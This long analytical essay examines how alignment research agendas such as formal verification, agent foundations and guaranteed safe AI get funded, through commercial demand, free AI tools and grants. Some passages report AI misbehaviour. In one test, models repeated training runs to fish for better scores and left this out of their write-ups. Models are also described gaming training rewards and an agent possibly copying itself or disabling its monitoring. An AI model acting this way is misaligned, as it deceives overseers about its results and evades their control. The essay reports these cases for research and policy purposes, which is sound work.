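The engineers begin with a world model, a mathematical description of what could happen after each action the drone might take. It would cover wind, battery charge and the movements of people nearby. Because nobody can predict exactly where a person will walk, the engineers could model a person as able to move in any direction at up to a certain speed. They would then require the drone to be safe whatever that person did.

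The safety specification comes next and uses the terms of the world model. It might require that the drone have less than a one-in-a-million chance of coming within five metres of a person during a flight. The verifier then looks for a proof that the drone's planned actions meet this requirement. If it cannot find an exact proof, it may still prove an upper limit on the chance of failure. The verifier can be very complicated, because a short, simple program can check the finished proof.

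The drone would need another safeguard in flight, since the world model might be wrong. Software would compare the model's predictions with what happened. If they disagreed, a simple backup controller would take over and land the drone.

The length of the task matters a great deal. If the world model has at most a chance $\varepsilon$ of being wrong at each step, then something proved for $n$ steps will hold in reality with a probability of at least

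$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

Suppose the model has a one in 100,000 chance of being wrong each second. A guarantee for a one-hour flight then holds with a probability of at least 96%. For a month of continuous operation, that minimum falls to almost zero, so the guarantee is worthless. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues.

HACMS built a simple system similar to this design. In the program's last phase, the Boeing helicopter carried verified software that overrode everything else if the helicopter was about to leave a permitted area. The override worked even when the researchers simulated a disloyal mechanic or a camera with malicious software already installed. The specification was easy to write because it was a boundary on a map.

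### The hardest step

All three parts are difficult for a general-purpose AI system. The verifier has the best prospects, since AI systems are rapidly getting better at writing proofs and a simple program can catch their mistakes.

A world model that included the economy or human behaviour would be enormously complicated. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that good enough models must be possible, because an AI system could carry out a dangerous plan only if someone or something could predict the plan's effects quite accurately. People might still be unable to understand such a model or build it in time, but engineers can at least compare a model's predictions with events and correct it when it is wrong.

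Writing the specification is probably even harder, because no measurement shows whether it is right. People disagree about what counts as harm. Engineers could specify something easier to measure, but a capable system may then satisfy the measure in a way nobody wanted. If a hospital's AI system had to ensure that no patient died in the building, it could send dying patients home. Forbidding the system to do anything it believes is harmful wouldn't avoid the difficulty, because engineers would need a reliable way to find out what it believes.

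Learning the specification from people's choices is also difficult, because many different sets of preferences can explain the same choices, even with unlimited data. A system that followed a very cautious rule, such as having no effect on the outside world, would be safer but, like the program that always returned an empty list, couldn't do most useful work.

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that other approaches to AI safety also require specifying what an AI system should aim for. They expect AI to help by finding cases in which two proposed specifications give different answers. A similar method worked for the 15 developers, who could look at a short list of numbers and say which answer they wanted. Judging two economic plans whose effects would appear over twenty years would be much harder.

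The behaviour of a whole system is sometimes easier to specify than that of its parts. Nobody can define exactly which patterns of pixels show a pedestrian, but engineers can define a collision between a car and a person. This approach helps with physical machines that do a limited job, but much less with an assistant that gives advice, writes software and negotiates contracts.

### Where demand stops

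Customers pay for proofs when they can write down what they want and soon notice the benefit. A bank could ask for proof that the software around an AI agent will never send more than $10,000 without a person's approval. Pramaana's customers can use tax rules that lawmakers have already written. Its system withholds any answer it cannot prove, which may be acceptable to an accountant who could be fined for a wrong answer.

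The same policy would make a general assistant useless. If someone asks how to comfort a grieving friend, nobody could use an existing set of rules to prove that a sensible reply is harmless. Nobody can yet write a specification for "does no serious harm" that covers everything such an assistant does. An AI company that waited for that specification would have no assistant to sell, while its rivals sold theirs without a guarantee.

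Formal verification of an AI system's actions lacks most of what made deep networks attractive for speech recognition. Engineers could not just add it to an existing product, because a guaranteed safe assistant would need a world model and a specification before it could answer any questions. AI companies would like their systems to be safe, but no product depends on this particular result. Public programmes, such as Britain's Safeguarded AI, fund some of the work.

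Dalrymple and colleagues hope that formal verification will start with narrower products. Their examples include DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that provably stop working outside a permitted area. Engineers could specify these properties far more easily than harm in general. It is less clear who would buy the products, because a laboratory gains little from a machine that rejects more orders, and a company that buys AI chips does not want to restrict where it can use them.

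### Will the market help alignment or draw people away?

There is a good case that paying customers will make formal verification more useful for alignment, because their money pays for better proof tools, which alignment researchers can use too. &Truth, which AI-safety investors helped to fund, plans to release its basic libraries as open-source software. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, identifies Clark Barrett as one of &Truth's founders, and he is also one of the researchers behind the guaranteed safe AI proposal.

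Some commercial products might protect people directly. A company could put an AI agent in the position of the HACMS attackers, with full control of one compartment and no way into the rest of the computer. That would help if the agent tried to copy itself or disable its monitoring. But a useful agent has to send something out, such as advice or code, and it could still do harm through any output that people accepted.

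The first reason to worry is that there are few experts. Investors valued Axiom at about $80 million per employee, and a university can't compete with that for the same people. Inc. Russia mentions a university researcher who built an AI tool for verifying encryption software and joined &Truth in August 2026. If the best people spend the next few years proving that programs don't crash, work on specifying harm will be delayed. Demand for better speech recognition may have drawn researchers away from neural networks in the same way.

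Nobody seems to have measured how many people the start-ups have drawn from alignment work, and Barrett's move could support either view. The loss is probably small for now, since few of the people these companies hire would otherwise have tried to define harm. Automation should also reduce the need for experts who write proofs by hand. But very few people work on specifications and world models for general AI systems, so losing even a handful could matter.

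Companies will probably build a very good verifier without alignment funding, but they have much less reason to build the other two parts. They will improve specifications for code, where a customer can look at an example and say what the program should have done. That skill may transfer to drones, laboratory machines and agents with fixed spending limits, but it is unlikely to produce a definition of serious harm, because no customer is asking for one.

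Formal verification therefore only partly fits the premise that no firm has a reason to pay for the results of neglected alignment agendas. Firms have a reason to pay for verifying chips and ordinary software, and the recent investments suggest that the same is true of AI-written code. They still largely lack a reason to pay for guarantees about what a general-purpose AI system does in the world. A funder who cares about those guarantees can leave paying customers to fund most of the proof tools and spend the money on specifications and world models.

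## Free tools from commercial AI progress

Gamers with no interest in neural networks paid for the development of the graphics processors that neural networks came to depend on. A neglected alignment agenda could benefit from commercial AI in the same way. AI companies are building systems that write proofs and run experiments, partly to sell them and partly to speed up their own research. Anyone can then use these systems to work on agent foundations or specifications, even if no customer wants the result. If the systems help enough, the lack of commercial demand for this research matters much less.

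Commercial AI progress could help in three ways. AI systems can write machine-checked proofs, which both agendas need. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, can do the work of research staff. Both kinds of work may become cheap enough that two people with a small grant can do what used to take a laboratory.

### Proofs from an author nobody has to trust

A small program called a kernel checks every step of a formal proof, so the proof's author doesn't have to be reliable. An AI system can make a thousand bad attempts and waste only computing time. People still have to check the statement being proved. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has a short statement and a proof hundreds of pages long. If both are in Lean, a reader only has to check that the Lean statement matches the theorem.

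AI companies want this skill for their own reasons. They train models by rewarding success at difficult tasks, and models sometimes earn the reward without doing the task. A faulty program can pass ten tests and fail the eleventh, but a proof has to cover every case, which makes cheating much harder. David Dalrymple, lead author of the guaranteed safe AI proposal, made this point in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

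ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for research proposals, cites a 2025 test on 12,504 specifications. Ordinary language models wrote programs with valid proofs for 82% of the tasks in one verification language but only 27% of those in Lean. Models have since written Lean proofs that settled an open question in agent foundations.

The question came from Wentworth and Lorell's work on concepts that different minds share. Such a concept can be deterministic, so that the observations fix its value exactly, or stochastic, so that some randomness remains. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that wherever a stochastic concept roughly meets their conditions, some deterministic concept does too:

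$$E_{\text{det}} \le C \times E_{\text{stoch}}$$

Each $E$ measures how far a concept falls short of the conditions, and the same constant $C$ has to work for every pair of observations with finitely many possible values. They once thought they had a proof with $C = 9$, until two other researchers found a mistake in it. In 2026 Lorell spent about a month getting language models to write a new proof in Lean, which gave $C = 1771$. Other people, also using AI, cut the constant to 698, then 517, then 96, and eventually below 7. Another researcher had already written the conjecture in Lean by hand, and Lorell's proof worked for that version too, so it is very unlikely that the models proved the wrong statement.

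The models improved a lot in a short time. In *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, an online discussion that began in March 2026, one of Lorell's collaborators described them as mostly a better search engine and almost always useless for anything new. But they have improved much more at finishing proofs than at deciding what to prove. When Wentworth announced Lorell's result, he still found the models' suggestions for next steps mostly useless. One person who had used a lot of computing on the conjecture doubted that it was especially important to the wider agenda.

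### How Safeguarded AI changed course

ARIA has made a larger bet on free tools. In 2024 it started Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme under Dalrymple, to develop the kind of guarantee that he and his co-authors had proposed. On an early version of its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA said the aim was to develop safety standards for "transformational AI". It planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should affect the world only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks the AI's output against a specification before anyone acts on it.

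The programme had three strands. The first was to build the tools, including a language for world models and specifications, and software to check proofs. The second was to give £18 million to a single non-profit to develop AI systems that could use these tools. The third was to apply the results in areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. Nine teams were working on applications by April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

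In November 2025, shortly before applications for the £18 million closed, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand. Dalrymple explained that each of the last four or five leading models had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the abilities the strand was meant to develop would soon arrive "by default". He had already concluded that ARIA would probably reject every applicant, and he agreed when a colleague suggested stopping immediately.

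ARIA next changed the applications strand, dropping a planned second round of projects in physical industries and turning to cybersecurity. The original plan had assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, and that a gatekeeper could then become the safer way to give people access to it. ARIA concluded that rapid progress had proved this assumption false. Dalrymple then became an adviser to the programme, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run it from the start, took over as director.

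In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann moved the £18 million to the tools. She judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and that the programme should instead focus on making society more resilient. The same month, ARIA offered £20 million for cybersecurity work. It planned to fund three to six teams to build software with proofs of its main security properties. In each eight-week cycle, a team builds and verifies something for six weeks, an independent team attacks it for one week, and the last week is for reviewing the results and choosing the next target. ARIA was still accepting applications from new teams in December 2026. The programme ends in late 2027.

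ARIA's bet on free provers looks good so far. ARIA avoided spending about 30% of its budget on abilities that commercial models were acquiring anyway, but it is still paying for much that companies have not supplied. Ammann's list of what is missing includes a common mathematical language for systems that mix software, physical processes and chance, ways for people to write and audit specifications, and fair procedures for deciding how much risk to accept. She expects the specifications and assumptions to need the most careful checking as proofs become easier to produce, because every guarantee will depend on them.

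The choice of cybersecurity is less encouraging for alignment. ARIA had good reasons for it, since AI is making attacks cheaper and software gives quick feedback, but it is also the part of formal verification that already has customers and several hundred million dollars from investors. The tools may later help with guarantees about the behaviour of powerful AI, and Ammann still wants to extend them to physical systems. But free provers did not give anyone a reason to adopt a gatekeeper, and the progress that made them free also made it harder to get agreement on one.

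### How much faster would a project run?

How much free proofs help depends on how much of a project consists of finding them. If finding proofs takes a fraction $p$ of the time and AI makes that part $s$ times faster, the whole project speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If AI does the proofs instantly, $p/s$ falls to zero. A 100-week project with 90 weeks of proof search then takes 10 weeks, which is ten times faster. If only 30 of the 100 weeks are proof search, the project still takes 70 weeks, which is about 1.4 times faster.

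| Share of the project spent finding proofs | AI finds proofs ten times faster | AI finds proofs instantly |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.3 times faster | 10 times faster |
| 60% | 2.2 times faster | 2.5 times faster |
| 30% | 1.4 times faster | 1.4 times faster |

The bottom row barely changes, so a project of that kind gains almost nothing from further improvements once provers are fairly good.

Software verification is near the top of the table. The seL4 team spent 11 person-years on proof and two on design and coding, so proof was about 85% of the work, and the project would have run 6.5 times faster if the proofs had taken no time. Both figures are probably slightly too high, because some of the 11 person-years must have gone into working out exactly what to prove. Proof is also a smaller share of the work when nobody has written down what the system should do. ARIA points out in its call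 for proposals that the only specification of a processor's behaviour is often a prose document of several hundred pages, with ambiguities that come to light when two manufacturers interpret it differently. Someone has to resolve those ambiguities before a prover can start.

Nobody seems to have measured the share for agent foundations, but it is much closer to 30% than to 90%. In *Agent foundations*, Altair describes days of reading mathematics, pacing, and trying to formulate theorems as well as prove them. He says researchers are still working out which mathematical objects to study. A modern theorem prover might have found many of the proofs in "Logical Induction", but only after somebody had thought of treating beliefs as market prices.

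Choosing definitions and proving theorems overlap somewhat, though the formula treats them as separate jobs. A researcher with a free prover could try twenty definitions in a week and keep the ones that give the expected theorems. Finding a counterexample quickly can also save months. Wentworth and Lorell had offered money for solving another conjecture, and an independent researcher, Grisha Pochuev, used AI and Lean to show that it was false. The agenda could therefore gain much more than 1.4 times.

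But researchers also choose better definitions because of what they learn from proofs, and they learn little from a proof they can't read. Lorell didn't even try to translate his first proof into prose. People kept working on the constant partly because they expected a proof that got close to its true value to explain why the theorem holds, which the proof that gave 1,771 did not. Allowing for both effects, free proofs might make agent foundations research about twice as fast, though this is only a guess. A tenfold gain would require proof search to be nearly all of the work, which it clearly isn't.

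A prover could also speed up research in the wrong direction. Altair doesn't think experiments would help him, because the powerful agents he wants to understand don't exist yet. One critic replied that most elegant mathematics never applies to anything, and that only experiments can show whether a theory of agents describes real ones. Another reader countered that Turing machines and information theory began as mathematics and turned out to be extremely useful. A prover can't settle this argument, because it would work just as quickly on definitions that describe no real agent.

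### AI agents as researchers

All these estimates assume that people choose the definitions. If AI agents could choose them too, the speed-up could be far larger. There is no good test of this in agent foundations, but researchers have tested agents on open-ended questions in machine learning.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the central questions of two papers that had not yet been published. The agent therefore couldn't look up the answers, and the papers' authors, who had spent months on the same questions, could grade its work. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables is receiving data unlike its training data. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. For each question, it had six days,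 $3,000 for model use, and credit for graphics processors.

The AI handled all the engineering. It reviewed the literature, repaired machines that kept crashing and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected it to get stuck on errors. But the researchers scored the two papers it wrote 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

Judging by the logs, the agent's problem was bad judgement more than lack of skill. It set aside about 42 hours to explore ideas for the persona question but settled on a method after five. In both projects it tried its most ambitious idea first, tested it on too little data, and gave it up for something weaker. A second AI system reviewed the drafts over fifteen rounds of revision and never accepted one. Many of its criticisms matched those the human authors later made. The agent responded by adding caveats and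 narrowing its claims, but it needed to start again with a better experiment. Both projects ended with more than half of the model budget unspent.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the same failures appeared.

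Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested AI agents on a task with a definite score. The agents had to invent a way of training language models that would match a recent human method, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models had never seen the paper describing that method and had no internet access. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, adjusted for how much it slowed training, and seems to have been copied from older methods. Claude Fable 5's method gave no real improvement.

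Both models made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score, and their reasoning shows that they did so knowingly. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol left its repeats out of its write-up. By contrast, Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that their agents had hidden or misrepresented data, and those agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them. The tasks may explain the difference, because Owen and Bye's agents had a score to improve and the others did not.

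Newer models did better on Owen and Bye's task, but they had probably seen the paper in training. Even with that advantage, neither GPT-6 Astra nor Fable 5.1 fully matched the original result. In November 2026, Epoch AI, the research group behind this test, tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met Epoch's standard for an employee.

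These results could soon be out of date. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. Rates for different kinds of work ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the software that runs finished models. Agent foundations mostly needs people who can tell when a definition is wrong and start again, and the agents in the two-paper test were worst at this. Nobody knows how soon they will improve. A funder would be unwise to assume either that free tools already provide this skill or that they won't.

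### Cheap labour goes where checking is easy

AI agents are already good at alignment research on problems that public benchmarks can measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten such problems, including deception, flattery and obeying harmful requests. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each one on a small model for about half an hour, and built on whichever scored best. The best methods closed 82% of the gap to a perfect score for deception and 26% for flattery. For all ten problems, the best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

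Chen and colleagues compared these methods with ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. On average, the agents overtook the best human ideas after six hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so six hours from five agents cost around $120, compared with $1,200 for one researcher's full day. The comparison is tilted toward the agents, because only they could test and revise their ideas as often as they liked. The $120 also excludes the cost of the processors. Even so, companies can now improve benchmark scores very cheaply.

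Chen and colleagues chose the ten problems because each comes with a test. They set aside harder problems, such as how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot judge. The same agents would be far less useful there, because nobody could tell them which of their 150 ideas was best. Their labour therefore mainly improves methods that developers can already measure and use. A neglected agenda then has to compete with stronger established methods, as neural networks did while companies were refining older speech recognisers.

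The new non-profit Resolution is betting that theory will be easier to automate. Its founders, most of whom come from the UK AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus, argue that proofs are much better than experiments for deciding which of many machine-made ideas to keep. Lorell's collaborators, for example, could accept each new constant without reading the proof, which nobody can do with noisy experimental results. But this only filters out bad proofs. If a definition of honesty has a loophole, a theorem about it can be correct and still be useless for understanding an honest machine.

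### The bill for free tools

The tools are free only in the sense that someone else paid to develop them. Users still pay for computing, and they want more of it as the agents become more useful. OpenAI reports that in October 2026 its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at customer prices, 62% more than a month earlier. The heaviest-using tenth of researchers each used at least $23,000 worth a day.

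Kosoy's two-person group spent about $400,000 in a year. That would cover the median OpenAI researcher's AI use for 167 days, with nothing left for salaries. A mathematician needs far fewer experiments than someone who trains large models, and Lorell got his proof without a large laboratory. But rich companies gain most from cheaper research labour, because they can run agents all day on anything they find promising, while a small group has to decide which questions are worth the money.

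ARIA expects the same in formal verification. Its cybersecurity teams will typically have two to four people, and each team may spend up to £200,000 on computing in an average eight-week cycle. Over the planned 15 months, that could be about half of a team's budget. AI has replaced years of expert labour with computing, which is a good trade for a funder, although the computing still needs funding.

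### The same tools speed up AI itself

AI tools also make alignment researchers' problem harder, which graphics processors did not do for neural network researchers. The people who build more capable AI use the same tools, and alignment researchers have to finish before those people do.

Faster tools can leave alignment researchers worse off if AI development speeds up even more. Suppose, hypothetically, that dangerous AI is ten years away and a theory for controlling it needs eight years of work. New tools then make work on the theory 1.4 times faster and AI development twice as fast. The theory now needs about 5.7 years, but the dangerous AI arrives in five, so the researchers miss a deadline they would have met without the tools.

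Agent foundations would come out ahead only if the numbers were much more favorable. AI agents do best when they have a score to improve, and capability research has plenty of those. Prime Intellect, an AI company, found that in a contest to train a small language model in fewer steps, the best agents did much better than the rest, though none invented a fundamentally new method. Small improvements of this sort are worth a lot to a company that trains large models. Few problems in agent foundations can be scored so easily.

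Alignment researchers can also speed up capabilities directly. Dalrymple invited AI companies to train their models on ARIA's open tools and called this a "win-win", since better models would make the tools more useful. But a model that gets better at formal proofs may also get better at other reasoning, including the reasoning needed to design its successor. Companies already have strong reasons to train on proofs, though, so ARIA's tools probably make little difference to this. Their benefit for defence against cyberattacks seems larger and more certain. This argument would be weaker for a theory that promised better learning algorithms, which is one reason Kosoy is careful about what she publishes.

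Ammann also lists the assumption that leading AI models will stay reasonably steerable until 2030, which the programme cannot test by itself and which Ammann treats as an open question. A kernel can check a proof from an untrustworthy system, but the people in the programme also want AI to help with models and specifications, where no kernel can catch a misleading suggestion. How much of that help they can safely accept depends on how well current alignment methods keep working.

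### Choosing the questions and using the answers

People who can choose good questions were already scarce, and their time becomes more valuable as research becomes easier to do. Owen and Bye had to check every result their agents reported, because the write-ups were misleading. Resolution, which exists to automate alignment theory, still plans to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. It has a $108 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, and another $52 million depends partly on whether it hires well.

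Free tools don't pay researchers' salaries either. When MIRI closed its agent foundations team, its former members had to spend research time looking for money, and a better theorem prover would not have changed that. Better tools might even make the work harder to fund if donors conclude that AI will soon do it for free.

The tools also do not create a use for the finished theory. If an AI company would not adopt a theorem about corrigibility because it had no place in a product, it still will not adopt the theorem when a machine can prove it in an afternoon. Easier proofs could help complete a theory sooner, but the lack of commercial demand was partly a problem of adoption, which only a better product or outside pressure would solve.

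Agents might still help with the product. They were best at engineering in the two-paper test, and agent foundations researchers have mostly lacked the staff for that work. If agents trained the models and ran the trials, even two or three theorists could test whether a reward taken from their theory makes a model easier to shut down. The theorists would still need to design the test, fix the scoring in advance and check for the kind of fishing that Owen and Bye caught, but a clear result would give a company something to try.

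## Grants from foundations and governments

Alignment theorists still need funding, and donors now have far more money for AI safety than in 2024, when MIRI parted ways with its agent foundations team.

### What a grant replaces

A grant makes two of the five conditions for commercial pull unnecessary. A donor who wants the world to be safer doesn't have to keep any of the gain, so it doesn't matter that rivals can copy a theorem. The return doesn't have to come soon either, at least in principle. A grant meets only half of a third condition, because it provides a budget for salaries, computing and a post stable enough for someone to spend five years on one problem, but the donor isn't going to use the result.

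The other two conditions are a measure that ranks rival methods and a place in a product. When a company puts a bad speech recogniser into a phone, customers complain within days. Nobody complains when a foundation funds a mistaken theory of corrigibility, so at the end of the grant the foundation relies on a report by grantees who want the grant renewed and on the opinions of a few experts, who may disagree.

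A funder can pay someone to build the missing measure. Academic researchers built ImageNet, for example. A funder has a harder time getting research into a product, because only the company that owns the product can put it there.

### The money available now

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, which mostly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

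Much of this pays for things other than alignment research. Mendel (2025), a member of the technical safety team, writes in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking* that the team made $40 million in grants in 2024 and would make over $140 million in 2025. *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, published in Transformer, an AI publication whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, gives a narrower count of about $12 million for technical alignment and oversight in 2024. Depending on the definition, the same funder spent $168 million, $40 million or $12 million on the problem in 2024.

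Governments have spent less. In July 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) started the Alignment Project with over £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and charities. In *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the UK government promised grants of up to £1 million each, up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon, and private investment for alignment start-ups. New partners later raised the total to £27 million, which works out at about £450,000 for each of the first 60 projects. One grant pays five researchers at a German institute to work full time for two years, according to the ELLIS Institute (2026).

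The UK AI Security Institute originally said that applications for another round would open in summer 2026. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says, without giving a reason, that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though the Institute expects to offer other academic grants. One reason may be that Geoffrey Irving, the Institute's chief scientist, and two members of the alignment team that ran the first round are among the founders of Resolution, the non-profit that hopes to automate alignment theory.

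AI companies also have a joint fund of over $10 million, to which several charities contribute. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the fund's most recent call for proposals covered cybersecurity, biosecurity and AI agents, and closed in January 2025.

### How much reaches theory and verification

These funders' announcements don't break down the money by research agenda, so any figure for theory is an estimate. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant is the $160 million for Resolution. It also gave $10 million to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Together these grants come to about 17% of the $1 billion expected for 2026. The share for theory could be lower, because Resolution will also run experiments and part of its grant is conditional. It could also be higher, because some smaller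 grants pay for theory.

The Alignment Project also seems receptive to theoretical work. Its first 60 projects include work in mathematics, learning theory and economics, and two of its advisers, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, praise it for seeking provable guarantees. One project, at Stanford, will build a general mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. This is close to the concerns of agent foundations, though its researchers might not call it that.

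Formal verification has done better still. ARIA's Safeguarded AI is about twice the size of the whole Alignment Project, and one much smaller grant led to a company. Jason Gross, a specialist in software verification, asked Coefficient Giving for $10,000 for computing. Mendel encouraged him to think bigger, and eventually gave him and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million. They founded Theorem, which later helped Anthropic verify open-source libraries, and they say they would probably not have aimed so high without the grant. Push funding paid for the start and investors then took over, as the biofuels example would suggest for a technology that is nearly ready.

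Agent foundations in the narrow sense gets much less. Resolution groups its research interests under five headings, and agent foundations is one item under game theory. Even that is provisional, because the final portfolio will depend on which research directors join. Kosoy's two-person group spends $400,000 a year, which is 0.04% of $1 billion. Whether grants are ending the neglect therefore depends on how broadly one defines the agenda. Mathematical alignment research as a whole now has substantial funding, but the study of embedded agents still relies on small sums from scattered donors.

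### Why a larger budget may not reach a small agenda

In November 2025 Coefficient Giving's technical team had three grant investigators, so each was responsible for about $47 million a year. To spend that on grants the size of Kosoy's annual budget, one investigator would have to approve nearly 120 a year, more than two a week. Five grants of $9.4 million would use the same money. A small grant isn't necessarily quicker to assess, and an unfamiliar branch of mathematics may take longer to judge than the renewal of a well-known organisation. When staff time is scarcer than money, it makes sense to give large grants to familiar groups, so small, unfamiliar projects lose out even if nobody objects to them.

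Coefficient Giving agrees that staff time is the limit. Its 2026 job advertisement, *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, states that "our biggest constraint is people, not funding". It has tried to save time by requiring only one person besides the investigator to approve most grants. Tsimerman's grant took 12 days from the first conversation, and Resolution's took six weeks, according to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Both were fast, but Tsimerman has won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, and Resolution is led by one of the most experienced people in alignment.

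Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient Giving's work on AI policy, publicly appealed for more staff in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026). He wrote that when a hiring round falls one person short, millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year. The writer Scott Alexander found this hard to believe. He could name five organisations that would each make good use of another $10 million, and he had worked for a different fund that hires people for a month or two to give away millions using common sense. He asked why Coefficient Giving couldn't do the same if that approach works.

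Muehlhauser replied that some good organisations want money from other sources, some could use more but not well enough to meet his team's standard, and others are waiting for someone to look at them. He also expected new staff to spend much of their time finding founders for projects that nobody has proposed yet. Alexander's point is strong for well-known organisations, since a non-specialist can see that a respected testing group could use more money, but it is weaker for agent foundations, where telling a promising definition from a useless one takes more than common sense.

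Expertise may therefore matter more than the number of staff. Mendel had worked mostly on mathematical theory before he became a grant-maker. A colleague, commenting on his article, thought that without him the team would have made fewer and worse grants in theory and in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Another commenter, who had criticized Coefficient Giving, came away from three calls with its staff thinking that it could fund work on the hardest parts of alignment, but that most of its grant-makers didn't understand those parts well enough to choose what to fund. The commenter suggested letting experienced researchers hand out some of the money part time. Resolution's grant includes a small budget of this kind.

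Funders short of time also rely on people they know. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Coefficient Giving usually finds projects through its own research rather than through applications. Muehlhauser said his team had closed an open call to concentrate on recruiting founders. That may well produce better organisations, but it leaves a mathematician who has met nobody in the field with one fewer place to apply.

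The Alignment Project showed how many such people there might be. Its open call drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, of which it shortlisted 101 and funded 60. But UK AISI acknowledged that its list of research questions was most detailed where its own teams and their collaborators had already worked, for example on having AI systems debate each other in front of a judge. Although it also invited proposals on other topics, applicants in the more detailed areas had a much clearer idea of what the funder wanted.

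Funders also tend to prefer quick results. The Alignment Project judged applications partly on feasibility and "actionability", and a plan to run trials on existing models will usually score better on both than a plan to look for the right definition of an agent. When renewing grants, Coefficient Giving favours groups that have performed well. It has also set up a team to plan for transformative AI arriving within a few years, though it thinks most of its work is also worth doing on longer timelines. A funder that expects transformative AI soon has good reason to ask when results will arrive, but by asking, it brings back the demand for a quick return that grants were supposed to remove.

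Finally, Resolution names the shortage of experienced researchers who could found new groups as one of the limits on funding, and admits that its own recruitment may make the shortage worse. It plans to hire experienced people rather than train beginners who need a lot of supervision. When an agenda has only a handful of senior people, each of them has to choose between doing research and teaching. Neural network research had an advantage when the field was marginal, because many of its researchers were professors, who train students as part of the job.

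### The reply that a small field needs little money

Perhaps none of this matters much, because a neglected agenda costs so little to fund. CIFAR's neural network programme had at most about 1.5 million Canadian dollars a year. CIFAR now also funds alignment, and *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four Canadian projects in the Alignment Project that will each receive up to $165,000 a year. Together they will receive up to $660,000 a year, nearly half the neural network programme's maximum budget.

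Universities paid the salaries of CIFAR's researchers, but many people in agent foundations have no university post, so a funder has to pay the whole cost. Even so, 20 full-time theorists at Kosoy's rate of about $200,000 each would cost $4 million a year, less than 0.5% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026.

The reply is right about keeping an agenda alive, but it also changes the explanation for the neglect. If $4 million would be enough, a general shortage of money for AI safety cannot explain why the field is underfunded. Either grant-makers have looked at the work and doubt it, or nobody with the right knowledge has had time to look. Giving the same grant-makers more money would not solve either problem, although adding one who understood the mathematics might solve the second.

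A rescue would cost more, because once a theory of corrigibility looked ready for a full trial, someone would have to train large models with it and compare the results with those of the best existing methods. Resolution thinks no theoretical alignment group has yet changed how companies train their leading models, and the $160 million grant is meant to fund Resolution's own attempt to do so. A foundation can now afford to fund such an attempt at one or two organisations, but it still can't make a company adopt what they find.

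### Fortunes from AI companies

Much more money may come from Anthropic. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares. In March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued that pledge at $37.8 billion. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* put it at $112 billion after the company went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a fund for public benefit, and it matches its employees' gifts of shares.

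Little of this money can have reached researchers yet, because many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Anthropic did let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion worth in February 2026, but nobody seems to have published how much of the proceeds went to AI safety. Much of the rest will go to other causes, such as global health or animal welfare. The value of the pledge also depends on the share price, which can fall quickly.

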